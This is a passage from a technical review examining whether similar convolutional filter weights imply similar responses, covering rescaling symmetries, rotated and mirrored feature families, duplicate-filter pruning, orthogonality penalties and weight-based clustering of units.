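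WeightLens produced a validated description for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. Golimblevskaia and colleagues had another language model rate the descriptions of about 250 features per layer. WeightLens descriptions generally scored higher than activation-based ones for clarity and for how reliably matching text activated the feature. Activation-based descriptions scored higher on whether the feature responds mainly to what the description mentions, which suggests that many features also depend on context that WeightLens misses.

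WeightLens worked well in early layers, where many features respond to particular tokens, but found fewer describable features in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama. This resembles the difference between first-layer convolutional filters, whose inputs are pixels, and deeper ones. But the percentages do not apply to vision networks, because language models lack the spatial kernels of a convolutional layer and transcoder features are easier to interpret than ordinary units. The percentages also depend on activations as well as weights, because the final step checks every token against the feature's activation. Activation-based descriptions also tended to be poor for features that WeightLens failed to describe.

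## Rescaled channels and transformed copies of a feature

The cosine between two deep filters also depends on the scale of their input channels, which can change without changing the network's output. For any $c > 0$, $\text{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\text{ReLU}(z)$, so multiplying a filter's weights and bias by $c$ multiplies its feature map by $c$. If every weight applied to that feature map is then divided by $c$, the next layer and the rest of the network compute the same values as before.

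### One network, many cosines

Suppose two units take the same two channels as input, with one weight per channel, and their filters are $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$. The cosine between the filters is $(9-1)/10 = 0.8$. The table shows what happens when we multiply the first channel by 3 or 9 and divide its weights by the same factor.

| Factor on first channel | Example patch | Filters | Cosine | Responses |
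|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(2, 1)$ | $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$ | 0.8 | 7 and 5 |
| 3 | $(6, 1)$ | $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ | 0 | 7 and 5 |
| 9 | $(18, 1)$ | $(\tfrac13, 1)$ and $(\tfrac13, -1)$ | −0.8 | 7 and 5 |

Every image produces the same responses in all three versions, so the images that activate the filters and the correlation between their responses are the same too. Changing the scaling factor can give these two filters any cosine between −1 and 1, as it can for any two such filters whose weights have the same sign on one channel and opposite signs on another. If the filters have a larger kernel on each channel instead of a single weight, rescaling can bring the cosine of the whole filters close to the cosine of their kernels on any channel where both have nonzero weights.

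Rescaling a channel changes both filters in the same way, so exact duplicates, like any two filters that point in the same direction, continue to do so. This rescaling doesn't arise in the first layer, because its inputs are pixels and no earlier filter sets their scale.

*Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (Bökman and Kahl, 2023) uses a result that shows how far this freedom extends. If $A$ and $B$ are invertible matrices and $\text{ReLU}(Ax) = B\,\text{ReLU}(x)$ for every $x$, then $A = B$, and this matrix only reorders the channels and multiplies each by a positive number. Reordering the channels affects all filters in the next layer in the same way, so it doesn't change their cosines, though it matters when comparing two networks. Within one network, only the rescaling makes the cosine ambiguous. Some architectures restrict this rescaling. For instance, when a skip connection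 adds the feature maps of two layers, matching channels must be scaled by the same factor.

Many networks are trained with weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights, which influences the scale of each channel. Let $A$ be the sum of squares of the weights going into a channel, and $B$ the sum of squares of all the weights applied to its output. Ignoring the bias, rescaling the channel by $c$ changes these weights' contribution to the penalty to $c^2A + B/c^2$, which is smallest when the two terms are equal. Weight decay therefore favours one scaling of the network, but the cosines between filters at that scaling don't necessarily match the similarity of their responses. $B$ includes the weights of every unit that takes input from the channel, so the cosine between two filters can depend on the size of a third unit's weights on that channel.

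### Fixing the scale

Batch normalisation moves this freedom to other parameters. If a filter's weights are multiplied by $c$, then its output $z$, the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ are too, and $(z-\mu)/\sigma$ stays the same, except for a slight difference caused by the tiny constant that implementations add to the variance. The length of the filter therefore no longer affects the scale of its channel. But batch normalisation then multiplies the result by a learned $\gamma$ and adds a learned $\beta$, and one can still multiply both by $c$ and divide the next layer's weights by $c$. Batch normalisation removes the ambiguity only if $\gamma$ is fixed, for example at 1 for every channel.

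Differences in channel scale can be removed after training, before the weights are compared. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (Kutomanov, 2026) divides each hidden unit's weights and bias by the length of its weight vector, then multiplies the unit's outgoing weights by that length. The procedure goes through the network layer by layer and stops before the output layer, which has no later layer to compensate for a change. Two networks that differ only in the scale of their channels end up with identical weights. In a network with batch normalisation, one must first merge the normalisation into the filter, which turns $w$ into $\gamma w/\sigma$. Otherwise one would divide by a length that has no effect on the output, and multiplying the outgoing weights by it would change what the network computes.

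Another option is to scale each channel to a standard deviation of 1 over the data. This also gives a unique answer, but it can differ from the one given by Kutomanov's normalisation. The earlier filters $(0.2, 1)$ and $(-0.2, 1)$ show the difference when their inputs are independent, have variances 100 and 1, and come from two channels whose own filters have length 1. Kutomanov's normalisation leaves the cosine at 0.92. Scaling by the standard deviations turns the filters into $(2, 1)$ and $(-2, 1)$, with a cosine of −0.6, which is exactly their response correlation. This scaling is better for judging whether similar filters respond to similar images, but it needs data as well as weights and still ignores correlations between inputs.

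Kutomanov uses the normalisation as a first step, then compares units by their activation regions. A unit's activation region is the set of inputs for which $w \cdot x + b > 0$. Among the sampled inputs that activate at least one of two units, the distance between the units is the fraction that activate only one. Multiplying a channel by a positive constant does not change which inputs activate it, so this distance does not depend on scale.

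The distance does depend on the bias, which is a disadvantage here. If two units have the same filter, but one is active on 10% of patches and the other, because of a lower bias, only on the strongest 1%, their distance is 0.9, although both rank all patches in the same order and have the same top images. Perpendicular filters can be closer than this. Without biases, and with inputs spread evenly in all directions, a third of the inputs that activate either unit activate both, which gives a distance of 0.67. The paper is a single-author draft that still has placeholders for missing citations, and its theory is for fully connected networks. But its argument that raw weights don't reliably show what a unit does also holds for convolutional layers, since the same rescaling applies to them.

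### Neuron families

Even after the scales are fixed, a second problem remains because two units can detect different versions of the same feature. Researchers at OpenAI sorted the 1,056 units in the first five layers of InceptionV1 by hand into families, such as curve detectors or boundary detectors. They looked at each unit's feature visualization, the images that activate it, the units it takes input from and the units it feeds into. They studied some units for months and others for only a few minutes. They suspected that some families are real groupings, but described others as categories of convenience.

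Many families consist of copies of one feature. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, collected examples from InceptionV1:

| How the copies differ | Examples |
|---|---|
| Rotation | curve, line and edge detectors; high-low frequency detectors |
| Colour | units for one hue in the centre and the opposite hue around it |
| Size | circle detectors, small in early layers and large in later ones |
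| Mirror image | dog snouts facing left or right; a human to the left or right of an animal |

A layer is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output in a corresponding way. In a family of curve detectors, for example, rotating the image moves activity from one unit to another. Ordinary convolutional layers are equivariant to shifts of the image by design, whereas rotated and mirrored copies of a feature arise in training. Olah and colleagues saw at least some of these copies in every model they had studied that was trained on natural images. Rotated copies are common in early layers, and mirrored pairs become more common in the middle of the network.

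The number of copies a family can have depends on the feature's symmetry. A curve looks the same only after a full turn, a line after half a turn, and some hatched textures after a quarter turn. Two kinds of change can also produce the same copy. Swapping the colours in a detector for green on the left and purple on the right gives the same result as rotating it by 180 degrees.

Some of the copies are less exact. Olah and colleagues include among them detectors for dog heads with short and long snouts, and units for similar features in humans and dogs. No simple operation on an image turns one into the other, so calling them "the same feature" takes more judgement than it does for rotated curves. Olah and colleagues also warn that a family may have gaps, or a member with slightly different connections.

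### Rotating the stimuli

Two units' feature visualizations can look like rotated versions of each other even if the units' responses are not related by rotation. A direct test is to take photographs that strongly activate one curve detector, rotate them in small steps and record the responses of the whole family. In InceptionV1, each curve detector responds most at its preferred angle and gradually less on either side of it, and as one detector stops responding, another starts.

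The researchers also drew artificial curves and varied their angle and radius. Some of these drawings activated a detector up to 24 standard deviations more than the average image did. The detectors responded to a wide range of radii but were selective for angle. The family of ten detectors in the fifth layer does not cover all angles evenly, and Gorton filled these gaps with sparse-autoencoder features.

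This test is much stronger evidence than a resemblance between pictures, because it checks a prediction about which unit should respond to an altered image. It shows that the images that two curve detectors respond to match after a rotation. It does not involve the units' weights, so it does not show whether their filters also match after a rotation.

Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, automated a similar test. Let $f_a(x)$ be the feature map of unit $a$ for image $x$, and let $g$ be a rotation. They compute

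$$E(a, g) = \max_{b}\; r\big(f_a(gx),\; g f_b(x)\big)$$

where $r$ is the correlation between two feature maps and $b$ ranges over all units in the layer. A high value means that some unit $b$ responds to the original image as $a$ responds to the rotated one. If $b$ is always $a$ itself, the unit does not care about the rotation.

In a small network with seven layers of 20 channels, trained on handwritten digits, the best match among the 20 channels was much higher than a channel's match with itself in the early and middle layers. Bruintjes and colleagues conclude that such networks mostly learn rotated versions of a feature in separate channels instead of learning channels that respond at every angle. Part of the difference comes from the measure, because the highest of 20 correlations is always at least as high as any given one and will usually exceed it even by chance. The scores fell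 with depth until the final pooling step. Training on rotated digits made no visible difference in the early and middle layers, even when the network was trained to classify the rotation as well as the digit.

### Why a rotated copy can have cosine 0

The Sobel filter has a cosine of 0 with its copy turned by 90 degrees. The versions for vertical and horizontal edges show why:

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 & 1 \\ -2 & 0 & 2 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}
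\quad\text{and}\quad
\begin{pmatrix} -1 & -2 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The four corners are the only positions where the vertical-edge and horizontal-edge filters both have non-zero weights. The products of those weights are 1, −1, −1 and 1, which add up to 0, so the cosine is 0, the value expected for two unrelated filters. The diagonal version in between, with rows $(-2,-1,0)$, $(-1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,2)$, has a cosine of 0.67 with the vertical-edge filter.

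The response correlation does not reveal the relation either. Mirroring a patch from left to right reverses the sign of the first filter's response and leaves the second's unchanged. If every patch is as likely as its mirror image, the positive and negative products of the two responses cancel, and the correlation before ReLU is exactly 0. The two units therefore appear unrelated in both their weights and their responses, although a person who sees edges in both sets of patches may call them similar.

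In the first layer, we can show that two filters are rotated copies by rotating one until it matches the other. Deeper filters need a further step because their input channels detect features at particular orientations. Suppose channel H detects short horizontal lines and channel V detects short vertical ones. The table compares three units with 3 × 3 kernels, where each weight is 1 or 0.

| Unit | Kernel on H | Kernel on V | Responds to | Cosine with A |
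|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | middle row | zero | a long horizontal line | 1 |
| B | zero | middle column | a long vertical line | 0 |
| C | middle column | zero | short horizontal lines stacked like a ladder | 0.33 |

Unit B is the rotated copy of A. Rotating A's kernels without changing the channels gives unit C, which detects a different pattern. But C has a higher cosine similarity with A than B does, because the kernels of A and C overlap in the centre, while A and B share no input channels.

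To obtain the copy, one has to rotate each kernel and also assign it to the channel that detects the rotated version of what the old channel detected. If $v_j$ is the kernel on channel $j$, $R$ rotates a kernel and $\pi(j)$ is the matching channel, then

$$v'_{\pi(j)} = R\,v_j$$

Olah and colleagues found this pattern in InceptionV1. They examined the weights connecting four curve detectors, spaced at 90-degree intervals, to the curve detectors in the previous layer. Each detector is excited by those at its own angle and inhibited by those at the opposite angle. From one detector to the next, the excitatory channels change and the spatial pattern of the weights rotates. They chose these four because their weights are unusually clean, so other curve detectors may fit the pattern less well.

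Sometimes only one of the two steps, rotating the kernels or changing the input channels, is necessary. High-low frequency detectors take input from channels for fine texture and smooth areas, which look much the same at any angle, so only the kernels have to rotate. Units that detect the same arrangement in different hues can use the same kernels with different channels.

### Mirrored copies in trained networks

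The most extensive evidence about weights concerns mirror images. Bökman and Kahl looked for pairs of channels whose responses match after a horizontal flip. When a VGG11 network was trained on CIFAR-10 with an extra penalty for giving an image and its mirror image different outputs, nearly every first-layer filter was either symmetric or had a mirrored twin. With ordinary training on flipped and unflipped images, the twins matched less closely.

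They tested all layers at once by mirroring every kernel in a network, reordering the channels so that the mirrored units lined up with the originals, and averaging the two sets of weights. If every unit is symmetric or has an exact mirrored copy, the average is the original network, so a drop in accuracy means that some matched filters differ. The VGG11 networks with ordinary training lost 4.0% of their accuracy, and those with the extra penalty lost 0.2%. Even networks that had never trained on flipped images lost only 5.0%, perhaps because photographs contain about as many left-facing things as right-facing ones.

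Two versions of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet lost 4.4 and 2.9 percentage points. Other researchers had reported a 20-point loss from averaging two separately trained ResNet-50s. The relative loss was larger, between 8% and 17%, in four networks trained without labels. All these figures include a correction that restores each channel's typical strength after averaging.

Bökman and Kahl chose the reordering by comparing responses and then averaged the weights, so their result bears on the assumption about filters. Units that respond alike after a flip evidently have similar weights after a flip, at least similar enough for the network to keep most of its accuracy. However, the result is about whole networks, so it does not give the cosine of any particular pair, and a few badly matched units could go unnoticed. The experiments also cover only horizontal flips.

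A network can treat an image and its mirror image alike without having a mirrored copy of every unit. Bökman and Kahl describe a case in which an important feature appears in several orientations in every image. Detecting one orientation is then enough, and a small network may do better to use its remaining units for something else. This could be one reason some families have gaps.

### Opposite signs

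Another common kind of copy differs only in polarity, like the paired Gabor filters of InceptionV1. Shang, Sohn and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units*, looked for such copies in AlexNet by pairing each filter with the one in the same layer that had the lowest cosine similarity to it. In the first layer, the paired filters look like negatives of each other, and their cosines are centred well below zero, compared with only slightly below zero for random filters of the same shape. This difference between trained and random filters shrinks with depth.

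Shang and colleagues attribute the opposite pairs to ReLU, which discards a filter's response to an edge of the opposite polarity. If later layers use both kinds of edge, the network has to learn a second filter. To test this explanation, they replaced ReLU with CReLU, which keeps both $\text{ReLU}(z)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-z)$ as separate channels, so one filter can provide both responses. In an ImageNet network with CReLU in its first four layers, the opposite pairs disappeared from those layers, and the lowest cosines between filters were similar to those of random filters.

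On CIFAR-10, a network with CReLU and half as many weights had an average error of 9.4%, compared with 10.2% for the original network.

The two units in an exact pair respond to patches that look alike to someone sorting them by shape, but the units are never active on the same patch. Their responses have a correlation of −1 before ReLU and, if the outputs before ReLU follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, −0.47 after it.

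Later layers evidently make some use of the difference between an edge and its negative. Shang and colleagues compared the weights that later units apply to the positive and negative channels of the same filter. If later units treated the two channels alike, these weights would have a correlation of 1. The average correlations in seven layers ranged from 0.13 to 0.46, compared with 0.08 to 0.17 for channels from different filters. They also trained networks that kept only the absolute value $|z|$, which discards polarity. With this change in the first four layers, the ImageNet error was 41.1%, compared with 39.8% for CReLU and 41.8% for ReLU, although the CReLU network had slightly more weights.

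The search used plain cosine similarity, which would miss an opposite that reads different channels, just as it misses the vertical-line detector in the example above. The weaker pairing in deeper layers therefore doesn't show that opposites are rare there.

### Choosing what counts as the same

A similarity score can include the allowed transformations explicitly. Let $G$ be a set of them, such as all rotations by multiples of 90 degrees. The score is then

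$$s_G(u, v) = \max_{g \in G}\, \cos(u, gv)$$

where $g$ changes the kernels and, in deeper layers, the channels. For the two Sobel filters, the plain cosine is 0 and this score is 1.

Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, uses a score of this form for features in the fifth layer of InceptionV1. A group crosscoder is a kind of sparse autoencoder that uses the layer's activations at one point in an image to predict the activations at the corresponding point in 32 versions of the image (16 rotations, each with and without a reflection). Each feature has a vector with 32 blocks, one per version. Rotating or reflecting a feature rearranges its blocks, and the similarity of two features is the highest cosine over all 32 rearrangements.

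A two-dimensional map based on these similarities showed distinct clusters, most of which matched families that researchers had earlier defined by hand. This suggests that the families do not just reflect the researchers' judgment. A map for an ordinary sparse autoencoder had less distinct clusters, but Gorton made it with the plain cosine, so the improvement may come from the new similarity score as much as from the new autoencoder. The blocks also show a feature's symmetry, since a line feature's blocks match after half a turn but a curve feature's match only after a full turn. The vectors describe activations, so these results do not show how similar the units' filters are.

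If such a score is used to test whether similar filters respond to similar images, the measure of image similarity has to allow the same transformations. Someone who counts all edges as similar images but compares weights with the plain cosine will find many pairs of dissimilar filters that respond to similar images. Someone who allows rotations only for the weights will make the opposite error and count filters as identical even when they respond to patches at right angles to each other. We would learn little about the network from either result. As with shifted kernels, a maximum over many transformations also needs a baseline from random filters.

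Deep filters are harder to compare because one must also know which channels correspond under a rotation. If the channels are matched by their responses to rotated images, as they were in the mirror experiments, the weight score already contains information about responses. Matching them by their weights avoids this, but it has to be done layer by layer from the pixels up, and any mistake carries over to the next layer.

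Which transformations a comparison should ignore depends on its purpose. A catalogue of what a network detects can reasonably list ten curve detectors as one family. Someone removing redundant units should treat them as separate, because without the detector for one angle the network may miss curves at that angle. A comparison should always ignore a change in the scale of a channel, because it has no effect on any response.

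## Tests within one network: redundancy, pruning and clustering

An easy, direct test of the assumption would be to plot the cosine similarity of two units' filters against the correlation of their responses, for every pair of units in a layer of a trained image classifier. Repeating this for each layer would test all three claims that make up the assumption. A limited literature search found no study that plots filter similarity against either response correlation or the similarity of activating images. The available evidence is indirect and comes from experiments that push filters together or apart, remove some of them, or sort units into groups.

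Truong and Hasson came closest with their 11 × 11 grid of units. They penalised differences between neighbours' weights or activations during training, then measured how strongly neighbours correlated in their incoming weights and in their activations. Penalising activation differences made neighbours' weights more correlated than in networks without a penalty. Penalising weight differences made neighbours' activations more correlated, and did so more than the activation penalty at every strength they tried.

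At the highest strength of the activation penalty, 21% of all 7,260 pairs of units had almost perfectly correlated activations while many others stayed near zero, which was apparently a shortcut to satisfying the penalty. With the weight penalty, the share of pairs with almost perfectly correlated activations was 12% for handwritten digits and 19% for CIFAR-10. But Truong and Hasson show weight correlations and activation correlations as separate distributions, so readers cannot tell whether the pairs with the most correlated weights also have the most correlated activations. These units also belong to a fully connected layer, and training forced their similarity.

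### Merging filters that are nearly the same

Pruning makes a trained network smaller by removing filters. *Filter Pruning based on Information Capacity and Independence* (2023) explicitly assumes that a filter very similar to the others around it tends to produce a feature map similar to theirs, so the network can more easily do without it.

For exact duplicates this is certain. Suppose two units have the same filter $w$ and bias $b$, and a unit in the next layer applies the weights $v_1$ and $v_2$ to their outputs. Then

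$$v_1\,\text{ReLU}(w\cdot x+b)+v_2\,\text{ReLU}(w\cdot x+b)=(v_1+v_2)\,\text{ReLU}(w\cdot x+b)$$

Deleting the second unit and adding its outgoing weight to that of the first leaves the network's output unchanged. *Building Efficient ConvNets using Redundant Feature Pruning* (2018) describes a method that omits this addition. It groups filters by weight similarity, keeps one from each group and discards the others along with their outgoing weights. Even if the filters in a group were identical, the next layer would lose part of its input until retraining compensated for the loss.

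Near-duplicates are less simple. If one replaces two filters by their average and adds up the outgoing weights, the next layer's input changes, for patches on which both units are active, by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(v_1-v_2)\,(w_1-w_2)\cdot x$$

(plus a similar term for the biases). This is small if the filters are close or if the next layer applies nearly the same weight to both units, so a harmless merger doesn't prove that the two units respond alike.

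RoyChowdhury, Sharma and Learned-Miller, in *Reducing Duplicate Filters in Deep Neural Networks*, tried such mergers on small networks trained on CIFAR-10. They first scaled every filter to length 1, as Kutomanov does, because filters that pointed in almost the same direction often differed widely in length. Then they linked all pairs of filters whose cosine similarity exceeded a threshold and replaced each connected group with its average.

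Many filters in the fully connected networks were near-duplicates. At a threshold of 0.9, a first layer with 500 units formed 277 groups, and a first layer with 1,000 units formed 356. Merging the near-duplicates removed most of the filters with little loss of accuracy, and worked better than removing the filters with the smallest weights.

In the convolutional network, by contrast, near-duplicates were uncommon in the first layer, even with 1,000 filters, and absent from later layers. A strict threshold therefore removed almost no filters, while a looser one merged filters that were different enough to reduce accuracy. Removing the filters with the smallest weights worked as well as merging, or better. RoyChowdhury and colleagues do not mention any retraining after the mergers, so replacing the filters probably reduced accuracy directly.

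That loss is evidence that moderately similar convolutional filters are not interchangeable, but a group can include filters less similar than the threshold. If filter A has a cosine of 0.9 with B, and B has a cosine of 0.9 with C, all three end up in one group, although the cosine between A and C may be as low as 0.62. The search also used the plain cosine, which misses units that use different channels for the same purpose. It found no two filters with nearly the same weights in later layers, but some units there may still have had nearly the same function.

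### Why geometric-median pruning is weak evidence

A well-known pruning method removes the filters closest to the geometric median of a layer's filters, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. The reasoning is that the remaining filters can replace the removed ones. A version that needs less computation removes the filters with the smallest sum of distances to all the others. *Filter Pruning based on Information Capacity and Independence* also uses this sum to measure similarity.

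Huang, Shao and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Pruning Criteria for Convolutional Neural Network*, found that these scores mostly measure the length of a filter. In most convolutional layers, the scores ranked the filters in nearly the same order as a plain measure of length, with rank correlations above 0.9. In one layer of VGG-16, the first eight filters to be removed were the same whether the filters were ranked by the sum of distances or by the sum of the absolute weights. In a 56-layer ResNet, all the criteria also gave very similar accuracies after pruning and retraining.

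Their explanation is that the filters of a trained layer look roughly like independent draws from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. The geometric median is then close to zero, so a filter's distance from it is about the filter's length.

A duplicate has little effect on such a score. In a set of 256 filters of equal length, all perpendicular to each other except for two that are identical, each identical filter is at distance 0 from its twin and at the usual distance from the other 254. Its score is only 0.4% lower than that of a filter without a twin. Shortening a filter without a twin by 0.8% would lower its score by the same amount. The success of geometric-median pruning is therefore weak evidence about whether similar filters have the same function.

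The Gaussian description also fits the fact that near-duplicates are rare. Two random filters with 3 × 3 × 256 weights typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, and even the closest pair among 256 such filters would usually have a cosine below 0.1. Real layers have more structure, including the shifted and opposite copies found by Zhai, Shang and their colleagues. But if most cosines in a deep layer are this small, the claim that close filters respond alike applies to very few pairs, and the claim about ranking would depend mainly on small differences in cosine among nearly perpendicular pairs.

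### Making duplicates in order to remove them

Some pruning methods train filters to become more redundant before removing them. Ding, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Centripetal SGD for Pruning Very Deep Convolutional Networks with Complicated Structure*, move selected filters closer together during training until they are identical. The surplus copies can then be removed by the same algebra as above. Singh, Verma and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging Filter Correlations for Deep Model Compression*, pick the most correlated pairs of filters, retrain the network to make each pair as correlated as possible, and then drop one filter from each pair.

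Any accuracy lost by making filters identical is lost during this training, while the rest of the network adapts. If the method works, the network can do its task with fewer distinct filters, but this does not show that the filters responded to similar images before the training pushed them together. Singh and colleagues' extra step gives some reason to doubt that they did, since pairs that were already interchangeable would not need it.

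### Pruning by feature maps

Duan, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Network Compression via Central Filter*, compare filters by their feature maps, not their weights. They run a small sample of images through the network (128 for CIFAR-10 and 16 for ImageNet) and compute the average correlation between each pair of feature maps in a layer. These averages hardly changed with the number of images. The method then keeps the filters whose feature maps are most similar to many others, removes the filters they resemble, and adds the removed filters' outgoing kernels to those of the filter that stays.

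| Network and images | Original accuracy | Parameters removed | Accuracy after pruning and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.96% | 83.6% | 93.67% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.96% | 89.9% | 92.49% |
| GoogLeNet, CIFAR-10 | 95.05% | 55.6% | 94.70% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 93.26% | 47.1% | 93.59% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 93.26% | 77.6% | 92.19% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.15% | 36.9% | 75.08% |
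| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.15% | 68.2% | 70.26% |

The losses are small, but units with similar feature maps do not necessarily have similar filters. Duan and colleagues do not report how similar the weights of the merged filters were. They also do not compare their method with one based on weight similarity, so the table does not show whether similar feature maps or similar weights are the better guide to redundancy.

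The accuracy losses also do not measure how alike the merged units were, because the networks were retrained extensively. Duan and colleagues trained VGG-16 and ResNet-56 for another 30 passes through the data after pruning each layer. Merging similar units cannot by itself explain why the pruned ResNet-56 ended up more accurate than the original. An unpruned network with the same extra training would have been a useful comparison.

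In GoogLeNet, removing filters at random cut the parameters by 41.8%, and accuracy after retraining was 94.54%, only half a percentage point lower than before pruning. Removing the filters with the smallest weights cut the parameters by 42.9% and gave the same accuracy. Since even random pruning lowers accuracy so little, a small loss is not evidence that the removed filters had counterparts elsewhere in the layer.

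Other studies suggest that networks have spare capacity. *Feature Statistics Guided Efficient Filter Pruning* (2020) reports that nearly half of the feature maps in a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 varied very little and so may have contained little information. *RePr* (2018) describes a small network in which removing any one second-layer filter usually lowered accuracy by less than 1%. Removing such a filter can have little effect because the filter contributes little, even if no other filter does the same thing.

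Still, similarity made some difference in Duan and colleagues' study. Choosing filters at random within their procedure gave lower accuracy than choosing them by similarity, and keeping the *least* central units was worse still. Adding the outgoing kernels also helped in every layer they tested, and it helped more where the feature maps were more similar. This last result is the study's best evidence that the merged units shared a function, because adding the kernels works only if one feature map can replace another.

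This step is cruder than necessary because correlation ignores scale. If feature map B is always twice feature map A, their correlation is 1, but removing B should mean adding twice its outgoing kernel to A's. Duan and colleagues add the kernel unchanged and rely on retraining to correct the difference.

### Training filters to be perpendicular

If similar filters make a layer redundant, pushing them apart during training should help. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks*, add a penalty for this purpose. An older penalty requires only that filters at the same position be perpendicular to each other. Wang and colleagues also require every filter to be perpendicular to the shifted copies of the others and of itself, as far as they overlap. For a layer with filters $K$, the penalty is

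$$L_{\text{orth}}=\|\text{Conv}(K,K)-I\|^2$$

Here $\text{Conv}(K,K)$ collects the dot products of all pairs of filters at all overlapping shifts. The target $I$ is 1 for each filter paired with its own unshifted copy and 0 for everything else. The target of 1 discourages the filters from shrinking to zero, which Belmekki and colleagues' objective for two kernels allowed. Single-channel kernels can meet all of these conditions only in trivial cases, but filters with many channels are less constrained because positive and negative products from different channels can cancel.

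The penalty improved accuracy:

| Network and images | No penalty | Older penalty | Penalty including shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 75.3% | 76.5% | 78.1% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 76.7% | 77.5% | 78.7% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 78.5% | 78.8% | 79.5% |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | 73.30% | 73.32% | 74.13% |

On ImageNet, the older penalty made almost no difference, so the shifts seem to matter. But the better accuracy may not come from less similar responses, because the penalty also makes a layer amplify all input patterns by about the same factor, which can stabilise training.

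Wang and colleagues measured what they call filter similarity using guided backpropagation, not the filters' weights. Guided backpropagation traces a unit's activation back to the pixels, keeping only positive signals along the way. This gives each unit a pattern for each image, and the similarity of two units is the correlation between their patterns. In an ordinary ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet, this similarity increased with depth, as the number of channels grew from 128 to 512. In layer 27, the new penalty reduced it more than the older one did.

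Weight similarity, by contrast, seems to decrease with depth. RoyChowdhury and colleagues found near-duplicate filters only in the first layer of their convolutional network, and Zhai and colleagues generally found closer matches between shifted filters in earlier layers. So deeper units may depend on increasingly similar parts of the image while their filters become less alike. One would expect this if many channels carry related information, because perpendicular filters can then have highly correlated responses.

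The comparison is only suggestive, because the networks and measures differ. Backpropagated patterns from deep units also pass through the same earlier layers and often highlight the same object. For example, a unit for dog snouts and one for dog ears could both highlight the dog's head. The effect of the penalty in layer 27 is also hard to interpret, because Wang and colleagues applied it throughout the network, which changed that layer's inputs as well as its filters.

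### Clusters of connected units

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) asked whether the weights alone can be used to find groups of units with a common function. They represented the network as a graph, with units as nodes, and defined the links in two ways. In the weight graph, links join units in adjacent layers, and a link's strength is the sum of the absolute weights in the kernel connecting the two units, corrected for batch normalisation. In the correlation graph, a link's strength is the squared rank correlation between two units' activations before ReLU. To compute this for convolutional units, they first reduced each feature map to the sum of its absolute values.

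Hod and colleagues then used spectral clustering to divide each graph into groups with strong links inside and weak links between them. They did this once for the whole network and once for each layer together with its neighbouring layers. They split each group by layer and compared each resulting set with 19 random sets of the same size from the same layer.

The weight graph has no links within a layer, so two units of one layer share a cluster because they connect strongly to the same units in other layers, not because their filters are similar. A link's strength also doesn't depend on the signs or spatial pattern of the weights. If one unit applies the Sobel filter for vertical edges to a channel and another applies the version for horizontal edges, both links have a strength of 8, although the cosine of the two filters is 0. The strengths would also be equal if the second filter were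 the negative of the first. Units with nearly identical filters have nearly identical incoming links, but so do many units with different filters.

Hod and colleagues tested whether each set matters to the network by switching it off and recording the drop in accuracy. They tested whether the units in a set detect related things by optimising one image to activate the whole set, counting strong negative values as well as positive ones. A high total suggests that the units respond to features that can occur together.

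The table gives a Fisher statistic and an effect measure for each test. The Fisher statistic is about 0.98 if the sets are no different from random ones, and higher if unusually many of them outperform nearly all their random counterparts. The effect measure describes the average set, with 1 meaning equal to random. In each cell, the first number is for clustering the whole network and the second is for clustering by layer.

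| Network | Graph | Accuracy drop: Fisher | Accuracy drop: effect | Optimised image: Fisher | Optimised image: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | Weights | 2.13, 2.05 | 1.12, 1.06 | 1.32, 1.21 | 1.00, 1.02 |
| | Correlations | 1.46, 1.69 | 0.88, 0.93 | 1.34, 1.36 | 1.02, 1.03 |
| Small convolutional, digits | Weights | 1.29, 1.10 | 0.84, 0.81 | 1.10, 1.02 | 1.00, 1.00 |
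| | Correlations | 1.73, 1.46 | 1.08, 0.94 | 1.09, 1.05 | 0.93, 0.93 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Weights | 1.50, 1.15 | 0.68, 0.81 | 1.46, 1.00 | 0.87, 1.01 |
| | Correlations | 1.40, 1.56 | 0.93, 0.96 | 2.34, 2.67 | 1.33, 1.38 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | Weights | 2.54, 2.15 | 1.21, 1.17 | 1.72, 1.90 | 1.04, 1.08 |
| | Correlations | 1.89, 1.66 | 1.13, 1.06 | 1.82, 1.85 | 1.07, 1.06 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | Weights | – | – | 1.91, 2.23 | 1.06, 1.10 |
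| | Correlations | – | – | 1.87, 2.01 | 1.05, 1.08 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | Weights | 1.42, 1.29 | 0.93, 0.97 | – | – |
| | Correlations | 1.30, 1.31 | 0.98, 0.98 | – | – |

Hod and colleagues conclude that both graphs reveal important and coherent groups, and see no clear difference between the graphs. This is fair for the ImageNet networks. In VGG-16 and VGG-19, the weight graph, which uses no data, did about as well as the correlation graph on the optimised images. The effects are small, however. A value of 1.08 means the optimised image activated the average set about 17% more strongly than a random set.

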